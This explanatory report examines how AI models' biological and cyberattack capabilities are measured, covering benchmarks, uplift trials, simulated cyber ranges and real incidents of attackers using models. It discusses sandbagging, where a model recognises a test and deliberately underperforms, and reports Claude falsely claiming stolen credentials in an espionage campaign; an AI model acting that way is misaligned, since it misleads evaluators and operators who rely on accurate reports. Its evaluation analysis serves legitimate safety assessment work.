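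In EUREKA-Bench, the model develops new computational methods for problems such as predicting protein stability. OpenAI scores each method's accuracy and novelty separately. It reasons that scientific creativity could lead to dangerous lines of research that nobody has thought to test for. The benchmark is a very indirect measure of bioweapons risk, since a clever way to predict protein stability is far from being a weapon, and most people who would want such a method are legitimate scientists.

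Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, tested whether the model could carry out laboratory work in a simulation. The task was to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and check the results in two stages, which would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to design the experiment, operate the instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, without guidance once it had started.

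This test covers more of a compound task than any set of separate questions, and it includes recovery from errors. But a simulated experiment can go wrong only in ways that its designers thought of or that follow from the rules they programmed. The simulation also assumed a well-equipped, advanced facility, so its results are better evidence of what the model could do for a professional laboratory than for someone with a few borrowed instruments. OpenAI adds that it doesn't yet have a threshold for a worrying result.

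OpenAI also asked two leading pandemic experts to seek ideas from a version of the model without the usual safeguards. The experts deliberately used short, open-ended prompts, as a person with no specialist training might, and judged the model weak at combining known biology into new threats. Their verdict is reassuring mainly about novices, because an expert who guided the model might have got more from it.

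The results vary. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, thezvi notes that scores fell slightly on the tests for the "High" level of biological risk, where OpenAI places the model, and rose slightly on the tests for the level above. Sequitur found large improvements. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable, with mixed changes and no distinct step up from earlier models.

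These findings are compatible, because a model can get better at running a long simulated experiment without learning more virology. An average over all the tests would hide that. For a compound task, the improvement Sequitur found may matter more than a few points on a knowledge test that the model already passes easily, because earlier models tended to fail at connecting the steps.

### Computer security puzzles

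Skills are easier to test in computer security because the test can use a real program with a real weakness. The usual format is the capture-the-flag problem, like those Google DeepMind used. Scoring is simple because the model either finds the hidden text or doesn't.

Some benchmarks also score intermediate steps. Cybench, for example, has 40 problems from security competitions and breaks problems down into subtasks. If a model identified the vulnerable file but failed to exploit it, the subtask scores would show where it stopped. But a tester who gives the model the subtasks in order also tells it what steps to take, so the score doesn't measure whether the model can find those steps itself. A hint in LabBench has a similar effect.

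Competition problems are also guaranteed to have a solution, so they don't test whether a model gives up when it should. An intruder examining a company's systems has no such guarantee and may spend weeks on an approach that can't work.

Some of these tests are becoming too easy for the models. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a known weakness into a working exploit. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on it and that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100%. A perfect score shows that the model can solve the hardest problem in the set, but not whether it could solve much harder ones. Astra scored 42.4% on another benchmark, ExploitGym, which can therefore still measure improvement.

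Leaked answers are another reason to distrust a very high score. A model that saw the answers to 30% of the problems during training and can solve 60% of the rest would score 72%. OpenAI was concerned that ExploitBench answers might have leaked, so it built a new set of 20 serious weaknesses in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, that had become public more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this set while producing far less output, so leaked answers can't explain the whole improvement.

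OpenAI meant this test to measure whether Astra could exploit known weaknesses, but Astra also found two that nobody had reported and used them in its attack. A capable model may use any skill that helps, including ones the testers didn't intend to measure, so a test of one skill can end up measuring several.

Testers can avoid both leaked answers and tasks known to have a solution by using current software. Irregular, a security testing company, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model found an unknown memory fault in a widely used open-source database, then wrote an exploit that could run code with the same privileges as the database server. Irregular reproduced the fault in several versions of the program, including the latest. This result is much stronger evidence of a real skill than a solved puzzle, though an exploit is only one part of an attack.

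In June 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its GPT-5.6 models could find weaknesses and produce pieces of exploits but, in its tests, could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by themselves.

### What a failed test and a passed test can establish

NIST notes that weak results on a subtask can be more informative than strong ones. This is true only if the test would detect the skill in a model that had it.

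Suppose a tester thinks a model has a 50% chance of having a skill, and that a model without the skill would pass the test by luck 10% of the time. A failure should reassure the tester more if models with the skill would usually pass than if they would often fail.

| Chance that a model with the skill passes | Chance that the model has the skill although it failed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 5% |
| 80% | 18% |
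| 60% | 31% |
| 30% | 44% |

Failing the best test nearly rules the skill out, but failing a test as poor as the one in the last row hardly changes the tester's opinion.

Suppose the task needs ten skills, and the tester thinks the model has an independent 50% chance of having each one. The chance that it has all ten is about 0.1%. If the tester uses the best test in the table on one of the skills, a failure divides that chance by more than nine, while a pass less than doubles it.

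A pass means more when the test covers the bottleneck. If the tester is 95% sure that the model has each of nine skills but gives it only a 5% chance of having the tenth, the chance that it has all ten is about 3%. Passing the same test on the tenth skill raises the chance of having all ten to about 21%. It therefore makes sense to put the most effort into testing the stage that has so far held attackers back, even if a safe stand-in for that stage is the hardest to find.

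The argument from failure also requires that the skill is necessary, and this can change. A year or two ago, a model that failed a test of operating specialised protein-design tools probably could not have designed a useful protein. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes general models that design new proteins using only reasoning and ordinary code. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of attaching to five targets, although specialised models helped to supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test. A model that could do all of this without specialised models might fail the tool test and still have the protein-design ability it was meant to measure.

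Testers also have to draw out everything the model can do. A model that refuses to answer scores badly even if it has the knowledge, so SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 included a version without biological safeguards. Testers' time is limited too. SecureBio received access on October 26 and delivered its preliminary findings four days later, while a determined user could spend months learning how to get the best from a model.

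Sandbagging, where a model recognises a test and does worse on purpose, is the hardest case to rule out. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. thezvi thinks sandbagging is the best explanation for the flat biology scores, and points to possible signs of it in SecureBio's tests.

The evidence of sandbagging is suggestive at most. The model would have to sandbag selectively, since it improved a lot in Sequitur's simulation. Small differences between tests, or chance, could also produce a few slightly lower scores. But the suspicion alone makes a low score less reassuring. If a tester thinks there is a one in three chance that a model would hide a skill it has, even the best test in the table would detect the skill only about 63% of the time. If the model failed that test, there would still be a 29% chance that it has the skill.

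## Trials of whether a model helps people do the biological work

A model may answer troubleshooting questions better than virologists and still be little use to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to compare how well people do the work with and without it.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers usually recruit people with a known level of training, give them all the same task and randomly assign them to two groups, only one of which may use a model. If participants chose for themselves, the more motivated or those better with computers might all choose the model, and researchers couldn't separate the model's effect from the effect of those traits. Random assignment tends to even out such differences if the groups are large enough.

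The control group uses only the internet, which is the usual baseline for measuring uplift. Search engines now show AI-written summaries, so researchers have to block those for this group.

The task is a harmless stand-in, as in tests of models alone. Graders shouldn't know which group a piece of work came from. They record whether each person finished and how far each one got.

Researchers should also state before the trial which outcome is the main one. A trial that compares two groups on 20 independent outcomes, each tested at the usual 5% significance level, has a 64% chance of at least one false positive even if the model has no effect.

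### Plans on paper

In the first trials, people only wrote plans. In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest had small teams play malicious actors and plan an attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Experts scored how viable the plans were. Teams with one model did slightly worse than the internet-only teams and teams with the other did slightly better, but neither difference was distinguishable from chance. The comparison included only 36 people, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The models also had ordinary safeguards, and their refusals hindered the participants.

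OpenAI's 2024 trial was larger, with 50 experts with doctorates and 50 students. It had five research tasks and used a version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. Access to the model raised the experts' mean accuracy score by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI reported that the gains were not statistically significant.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and other critics disputed that verdict because they thought OpenAI's statistical correction was too strict. OpenAI had compared the groups on many outcomes, so it required stronger evidence for each one to guard against false alarms. It acknowledged that the experts' gain in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only outcome tested. The correction is standard, but in a small trial it makes a real effect easier to miss, and in a safety test missing a danger may be worse than raising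 a false alarm. OpenAI would have avoided most of the argument if it had named total accuracy as the main outcome in advance. The trial is weak evidence of a small gain.

Later trials found larger gains. In 2025 Anthropic had people write plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with the internet alone. This was below the fivefold gain that Anthropic had named as its level of concern. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the result still contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model with stricter safeguards. It also reports that earlier uplift trials had as few as 8 to 10 participants.

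When a threshold is stated as a ratio, the highest ratio a trial can show falls as the control group's score rises. If people without a model score 25%, even a perfect score by people with one is only four times as high, so the trial could never show a fivefold gain.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that novices with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory procedure compared with novices without one. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean they were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. An increase of this size would raise a success rate of 10% to about 34%, or a rate of 50% to about 82%.

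The results of these four trials went from no effect in early 2024 to a large one by the end of 2025. Better models are probably part of the reason, but the trials also differed in their tasks, participants, scoring and safeguards, so the figures don't measure how fast the models improved.

### Questions answered at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems, some multiple-choice and some requiring code. Novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87.

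The single figure combines results from two designs. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions over two months, alternating between working with models and without them. Another 47, who had a science background and could program, typically did one long task each, and the researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without models. Alternating controls well for differences in ability because each person is compared with themselves. But much of the result depends on ten people, and a different ten might have used the models better or worse.

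Accuracy can also remain low after a large relative improvement. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, puts accuracy at 5% without models and 17% with them. Someone using a model would be right more than three times as often, but still only about one time in six, and would need to know which answers to trust.

Novices using language models beat experts on three of the four sets that allowed the comparison. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 28% against the experts' 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no language models, while the novices had ample time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The result is therefore better evidence of what a patient beginner can get from a model than of who knows more virology.

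The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so many novices would have done better by copying the model's answer. Presumably some asked poor questions or rejected correct answers. This suggests that a trial with inexperienced users may understate what the same people could do after months of practice with the models. Inexperience may also matter less as models get better at working out what a confused user needs.

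Safeguards seem to have done little to hinder these participants. Almost 90% reported little difficulty getting the information they needed, unlike participants in RAND's earlier trial.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

None of these people had to do laboratory work. Until 2026, the published trials of hands-on work were very small or brief. In one, by Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory tried to get bacteria to make a precursor of insulin. Those who had a model seemed to do somewhat better, but ten people are too few to tell.

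Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the first large trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 novices worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop the models, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

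The trial randomly assigned 76 people to a group that could use the internet and 77 to a group that could also use the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using language models before being assigned to a group, so both groups started with the same training.

The first of the five tasks was a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid. Three core tasks followed: keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that cannot copy itself unaided. The last task was measuring an amount of RNA. Together, the tasks model the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence.

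The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how. Nobody taught them to use the equipment, and they had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could make as many attempts as they liked within the sessions, but they couldn't ask other people for help or study the tasks at home. Two coordinators mixed the samples from both groups before scientists assessed them, so the scientists didn't know who had produced each one.

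The main outcome, chosen in advance, was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without access. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports the success rates for the individual tasks.

| Task | Internet alone | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% |
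| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, though the one for growing cells came close. That difference was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions, where 80% of those with models succeeded, against 63% of those without. The group with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. This is the trial's best evidence that models helped with hands-on work, but it needs some caution because Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons, and because people who stay to the end may differ between groups.

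Keeping cells alive takes sterile technique and the ability to tell when they look unhealthy, skills people usually learn from a mentor. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells using search engines and videos. At least for this skill, tacit knowledge was a smaller barrier than the strongest versions of the tacit-knowledge argument imply.

Hong and colleagues also broke the last four tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of them, more people got through in the group with models than in the group without. The exception was the final step of assembling DNA. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has passed the first three, so a group that leads early will tend to lead at later steps too. A statistical analysis that accounted for the order of the steps estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that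 models helped people get further.

The researchers also pooled all five tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Given the data and the assumptions of the analysis, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that interval. A modest gain is most likely, but the interval also includes a slight harm and a more than twofold gain. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

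The models in this trial were of the same generation as those in Zhang and colleagues' study, and some were identical. The fourfold gain in written answers and the roughly 1.4-fold gain in the laboratory are measures of different things, so the ratio between them isn't meaningful. But the contrast is hard to explain unless much of what novices gain in written answers doesn't carry over to laboratory work.

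### How gains at the steps can vanish from the total

Models helped at nearly every step, yet slightly fewer people finished with them than without. Small numbers explain most of this discrepancy. Suppose models made completion 1.4 times as likely, raising it from 6.6% to 9.2%. A group of 77 would then average about seven completions instead of five, but by chance it would have four or fewer about 15% of the time.

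The effect of a gain also depends on which task it occurs in. Eleven more people succeeded at growing cells in the group with models than in the internet group, but that was the easiest core task, and most people who passed it failed at one of the others. In the internet group, 5 of the 42 people who grew cells completed all three core tasks. At that rate, eleven more people growing cells would add about one completion.

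Active Site explains the low share of participants who completed all three tasks as the product of the chances of success at each. Multiplying the rates in the table gives about 1.2% for the internet group and 2.0% for the group with models, well below the actual 6.6% and 5.2%. These products are too low because participants could try to produce the virus only after they had kept cells alive, and because the same able people tended to succeed at several tasks. Of the people who produced the virus, 5 of 9 in the internet group and 4 of 14 in the group with models completed all three tasks.

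For the same reason, an assessor should not cube the 1.42 estimate to get a 2.9-fold gain over three tasks. Hong and colleagues estimate 1.32 for the whole core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

So few participants completed the core tasks that the trial was unlikely to show whether the model helped. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to complete them. At the completion rate they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial would need roughly 1,700 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 9.2%. If half of the control group could finish, the same 1.4-fold gain would be a rise from 50% to 70%, and about 90 people per group would be enough. Researchers might therefore learn more from future trials by setting easier tasks or longer deadlines than by adding a few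 dozen participants.

The result counts against a very large effect, since a gain much above 2.6 times would be hard to reconcile with the data, but it does not show that models make no difference. In a forecasting study run alongside the trial, specialists and experienced forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models to complete the core tasks. Both groups found the work far harder than the forecasters expected, so these predicted completion rates were too high, although the ratio between them, 2.25, is compatible with the result.

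In some ways the tasks were easier than a real project. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers had simplified some of the work. The core tasks were also separate, so nobody had to produce the virus from the DNA they had assembled. A person who "completed the sequence" had passed three component tests, which is much less than carrying out the whole process.

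### Poor hands or poor advice

An obvious interpretation of the trial is that beginners knew what to do but lacked the skill to do it. The participants' experience partly supports this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show how a movement should look. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to see them as less useful, while those without models became more convinced that one would have helped.

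But the advice was often bad, especially for assembling DNA. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In November 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and Sanders of SecureBio and RAND, examined how much this mattered, using the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models.

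They concentrated on a step that requires no manual skill. Before assembling anything, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a suitable method for joining them, which anyone who could analyse the sequences correctly could do at a desk. According to the original count, 60 people in the group with models requested materials, and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 ended up with the correct products, so the difficulty seemed to lie mostly in the hands-on work.

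The notebooks showed, however, that many of the 56 had requested several pieces, some right and some wrong, and had then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 people used an incorrect combination, and four more had the right pieces but used the wrong method. That left 29 whose last attempt could have worked. The success rate at the hands-on part was therefore as high as 12 out of 29 (41%), rather than the 12 out of 56 (21%) implied by the original count.

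About half of the people who requested materials had failed before manual skill could matter, which substantially corrects the simple story about tacit knowledge. The models may not have caused all of these errors, since participants could have left out information the model needed or ignored good advice. The internet group, which could not have been misled by a model, did about as well at the task overall. The people who chose the right materials were probably more careful than the rest, so the others might have done worse than 41% at the bench even with those materials.

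Suppose, generously, that better advice had led all 60 to choose correctly and that 41% of them had then succeeded. About 25 people would have assembled the DNA instead of 12. Producing the virus would then have become the bottleneck, because only 14 people in the group did it. Without progress on that task, no more than 18% of the group could have completed the core sequence.

The SecureBio and RAND researchers report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most in the trial and handle badly written questions much better. The second improvement may matter more for novices, who ask many such questions. The researchers infer from these improvements that a new trial could find greater uplift.

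That prediction is reasonable but untested, because nobody has followed the newer models' answers in a laboratory. A participant who gets better advice early would also ask different questions later, perhaps at steps where the models are still weak. And someone who chooses the right materials would still have to do the work that more than half of the 29 well-prepared participants failed to finish.

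Newer models also have trouble with complete plans for this kind of work. *BenchBench-Cloning*, published in October 2026, tests whether models can design a full procedure for assembling DNA and getting cells to copy it. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 27% of the tasks that asked for a procedure. Even with ten attempts at each, it left 14 of those 50 tasks unsolved. When a model failed, it had typically done most of the work correctly but overlooked something an experienced biologist would routinely check. Missing basic knowledge was rarely the cause.

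A beginner may spend a week in the laboratory on a near miss of this kind that an expert might spot in a minute. The benchmark's tasks may be harder than the trial's simplified task, so its scores don't contradict the finding that models have stopped making particular mistakes. But the scores make it doubtful that bad advice is no longer a barrier.

### People and models that nobody has tested

As of November 2026, no one seems to have published a large laboratory trial with 2026 models. The existing estimate for novices therefore describes models that were more than a year old, used by people most of whom had one afternoon of instruction. Righetti, a co-author of the trial, warns in a post for METR (2026) that such trials measure a model's ability combined with the participants' ability to use it. For instance, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph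 of a failed experiment might have helped with troubleshooting. A motivated person with more time might do better.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that no published trial has tested whether a model improves what experts achieve in the laboratory. Several trials have tested experts on written work. In one that Anthropic reported in 2026, biologists with doctorates planned for a catastrophic biological scenario and scored 0.64 out of 1 with a model and 0.37 with the internet alone, although graders judged none of the plans fully workable. Experts can recognise a bad answer and already have the manual skill, so they could lose less of the model's help when they turn a written answer into a laboratory result. They might also gain less, because they need less help.

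The same goes for people in between, such as biology graduates with a year or two of laboratory work, and for teams whose members have different skills. Trials have also tested chatbots far more often than agents that run biological design tools.

Righetti thinks trials with expert teams are feasible but much harder to run. Experts are more difficult to recruit than students. Success is clearly defined when the task is growing cells, but much less so when a team is trying to design something new. Such research also needs stricter oversight because the results could be dangerous.

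Time is a larger obstacle to these trials than money. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one well-known set of written biology questions. But it took four people more than a year, and developers launched four new frontier models while it was running. Righetti proposes a new trial about every six months, with written tests for the models released in between. This would work only if developers can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which they cannot do once anyone can download the model and run it themselves.

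## Tests and incidents in which models carried out whole cyberattacks

The novices in Active Site's trial had eight weeks for five separate laboratory tasks. A model can attempt a whole cyberattack in a day or two, because testers can build the entire target in software. Some evidence also comes from real attacks, in which attackers used models against organisations.

### How a range tests linked steps

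On a cyber range, the model gets a goal and a starting point in a simulated network and has to work out the steps in between. Each step builds on what the model achieved in the previous one, and nobody supplies anything it overlooked. In a capture-the-flag problem, by contrast, the tester has already chosen the weakness and starts the model there.

Testers can report the average number of steps completed or the number of full completions. The average shows how far a typical attempt got and can register progress in a model that never finishes, but it counts every step equally, so a model that completes half the steps may have done much less than half the work. The number of full completions shows how often an attacker would have reached the goal. It is a closer measure of harm, since an intruder who completes 31 of 32 steps may leave with nothing, but a model that nearly finishes scores the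 same as one that barely starts.

### The Last Ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a 32-step range called "The Last Ones", in which a model has to work its way through a company's network and steal data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps form nine milestones, which testers can use to score partial progress. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a person 20 hours.

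AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives the results from April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of its 10 attempts.

Most of the improvement in the average came from the three attempts that Mythos Preview completed. Those three account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

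In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives an earlier figure of 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. By the product rule, a model needs about a 96% chance of success at each of 32 equally hard steps to finish 3 attempts in 10, and about 98% to finish 6 in 10.

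Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a 45% chance of finishing each attempt, their totals would still differ by three or more in about a quarter of such comparisons. Results on Cooling Tower, AISI's other range at the time, are further evidence that the later version was better. In this simulated attack on an industrial control system, the later version finished 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one had finished none.

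The earlier version had got stuck in the ordinary office part of Cooling Tower, so its failure showed little about whether it could have attacked the industrial equipment. Any test of linked steps has this drawback, because a model that fails an early step is never tested on the later ones. Testers therefore still need component tests alongside the ranges.

The Decoder reports that two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, nearly complete the full Last Ones simulation. AISI found that GLM-5.2, the best model that anyone could download in June 2026, was about four months behind the leading models on single-skill tasks and about seven months behind on the ranges. The larger gap on the ranges might mean that the ability to coordinate a long attack is harder to copy than the separate skills. But AISI has few ranges and treats this result as weaker evidence. A failed run also doesn't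 show whether the model lacked a security skill or lost track of its plan.

All these results come from a network without defenders. The model starts with access to the network, and nothing happens when it does something that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access, but AISI couldn't say how the model would do against well-defended ones.

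Adding the missing alarms could change the results a lot. If each of the 32 steps carried an independent 5% chance of alerting someone who then ended the attack, a model that always finished the undefended range would finish only 19% of the time.

### A harder network with no planted route

AISI responded by building harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The Last Ones was sure to have a solution, but the designers of Zero Energy planted no route through it, so the models had to find unintended weaknesses.

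AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) appeared on 1 December. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, and an unrelated fault cut short one more. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had nearly completed The Last Ones, failed every time. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a long-run success rate as low as about 78%, but luck clearly does not explain why the Astra models succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol failed.

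GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both runs cost far less than the specialist labour in Google DeepMind's survey of past attacks, where preparation alone often cost tens of thousands of dollars or more. The comparison is loose, because the survey covered different attacks and the $168 covers only work inside the range.

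AISI observed that, besides carrying out known steps reliably, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this on its earlier ranges. Earlier reports had stressed models' difficulty recovering from errors, but this no longer stopped them in these tests.

Tests of single skills showed a much smaller change. On Irregular's separate challenges, the average success rate rose from 94% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra for simulated network attacks, and from 85% to 100% for finding and exploiting weaknesses. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol always failed and GPT-6 Astra always succeeded. The product rule predicts this pattern for a long chain. However, the two organisations used different tasks, so greater reliability may explain only part of the jump, and the ability to do original research may explain the rest.

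On Irregular's challenges about evading detection, GPT-6 Astra did hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, scoring 52% to Sol's 51%. This skill mattered relatively little to the Zero Energy results, because the network ran automated security software but no person or AI system watched it and responded to the intrusion. Irregular also saw no successful attack on its fully hardened targets. This is compatible with AISI's result, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and a network without a security team lacks an important layer of defence.

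AISI lists other differences from a real target. It had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and one of the protections built into Windows. The network was small, had no real users and used no cloud services, which is unusual today. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, although they still had no login credentials. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting positions inside and outside the network.

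The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's advice to read the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". The findings are a reasonable lower bound on what the models can do, since a larger budget, better software around the model or a human guide could all improve the results, but they are a less reasonable one for attacks on a defended company, because a competent security team would lower the success rate.

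Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But many real networks may be less secure than Zero Energy, and Haigh thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

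### How fast the manageable tasks are getting longer

AISI also tracks an 80% time horizon for computer security tasks, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The horizon grows almost threefold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second.

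Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not say whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend, and its tasks are now too short to show which. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so testers can't tell how long a task would have to be before the model began to fail.

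AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text, such as parts of words) per task, whereas the ranges allow up to 100 million. The limit makes models from different years comparable but underestimates what recent ones can do. Task lengths are also uncertain, because AISI timed people on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. The choice of models matters less, since the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

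AISI calculated the trend from single-skill tasks, not from its ranges, so an assessor should not extend the curve to 20 hours to predict when models could complete a 20-hour attack. A long puzzle about one program may need fewer kinds of skill than a shorter attack on a whole network.

### People who used models to attack

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a group it believed was working for the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, from reconnaissance to sorting the stolen data. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as whether to move to the next stage.

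This campaign is better described as the work of a skilled team with a very productive assistant than as an attack by a model alone. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. A model can do 90% of the work and still be unable to run the operation, because the remaining 10% may contain the steps it would get wrong.

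Outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces that other defenders could use to check its account. Some also doubted that the automation was as extensive or as new as Anthropic suggested, since hackers have long used software to automate parts of their work. Anthropic could read the group's exchanges with Claude, so it was well placed to know which stages the model had worked on. The 80% to 90% figure deserves less confidence, because it depends on how one counts work and nobody outside the company has verified it.

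A harmful project can be split into requests that each look harmless. OpenAI has improved its safeguards' ability to assess several conversations together.

By late 2026, less skilled attackers were using agents for most stages of an intrusion. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes attacks carried out since August with ARTEX, a program its developer had offered for authorised security testing. The user states a goal in ordinary language. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, the program divides that goal into smaller tasks and gives them to several AI agents, while the user can watch and intervene. Some intrusions went from the choice of a target to privileged access in under three hours.

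The FBI says that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations against several targets at once. It is hard to tell from the known victims how often ARTEX works, because failed attempts are less likely to become known. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* gives one figure that includes failures. According to the security company CrowdStrike, a Chinese espionage group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine.

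The FBI says that another attack, through a backup service, "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' systems. iAfrica reports instead that the attackers attempted access to that many, and that the security company Huntress identified at least 162 as compromised. An assessor who counted every attempt as a completed attack would overstate the success rate by a factor of up to 14.

A low success rate per target does little to protect defenders if each attempt is cheap. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, says that agentic tools let attackers try more targets and more routes in less time, without changing their techniques or the weaknesses they look for. This supports Google DeepMind's decision to measure reduced cost as well as new abilities.

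### Malware that models wrote

In cases of AI-written malware, the model has helped with less of the attack. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a seller in Britain had used Claude to develop ransomware priced at $400 to $1,200. The seller apparently lacked the skill to build or repair its main components without Claude, but buyers still had to get the ransomware into a victim's network and collect a ransom.

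Google reported in November 2025 that some malware was querying a language model while it ran. Russian military hackers had used one such program against Ukraine, but several others were still experimental. In January 2026, the security company Check Point described VoidLink, an elaborate malware framework of about 88,000 lines of code. Check Point concluded that a single developer had probably built it mainly with AI, and had a working version in under a week. This is good evidence that AI can help one person do the work of a programming team, though this developer seems to have been highly skilled already.

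A criminal's program can be difficult to tell from a researcher's. In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware. The program was a prototype that researchers at New York University had built for a study, and it had not been used in an attack.

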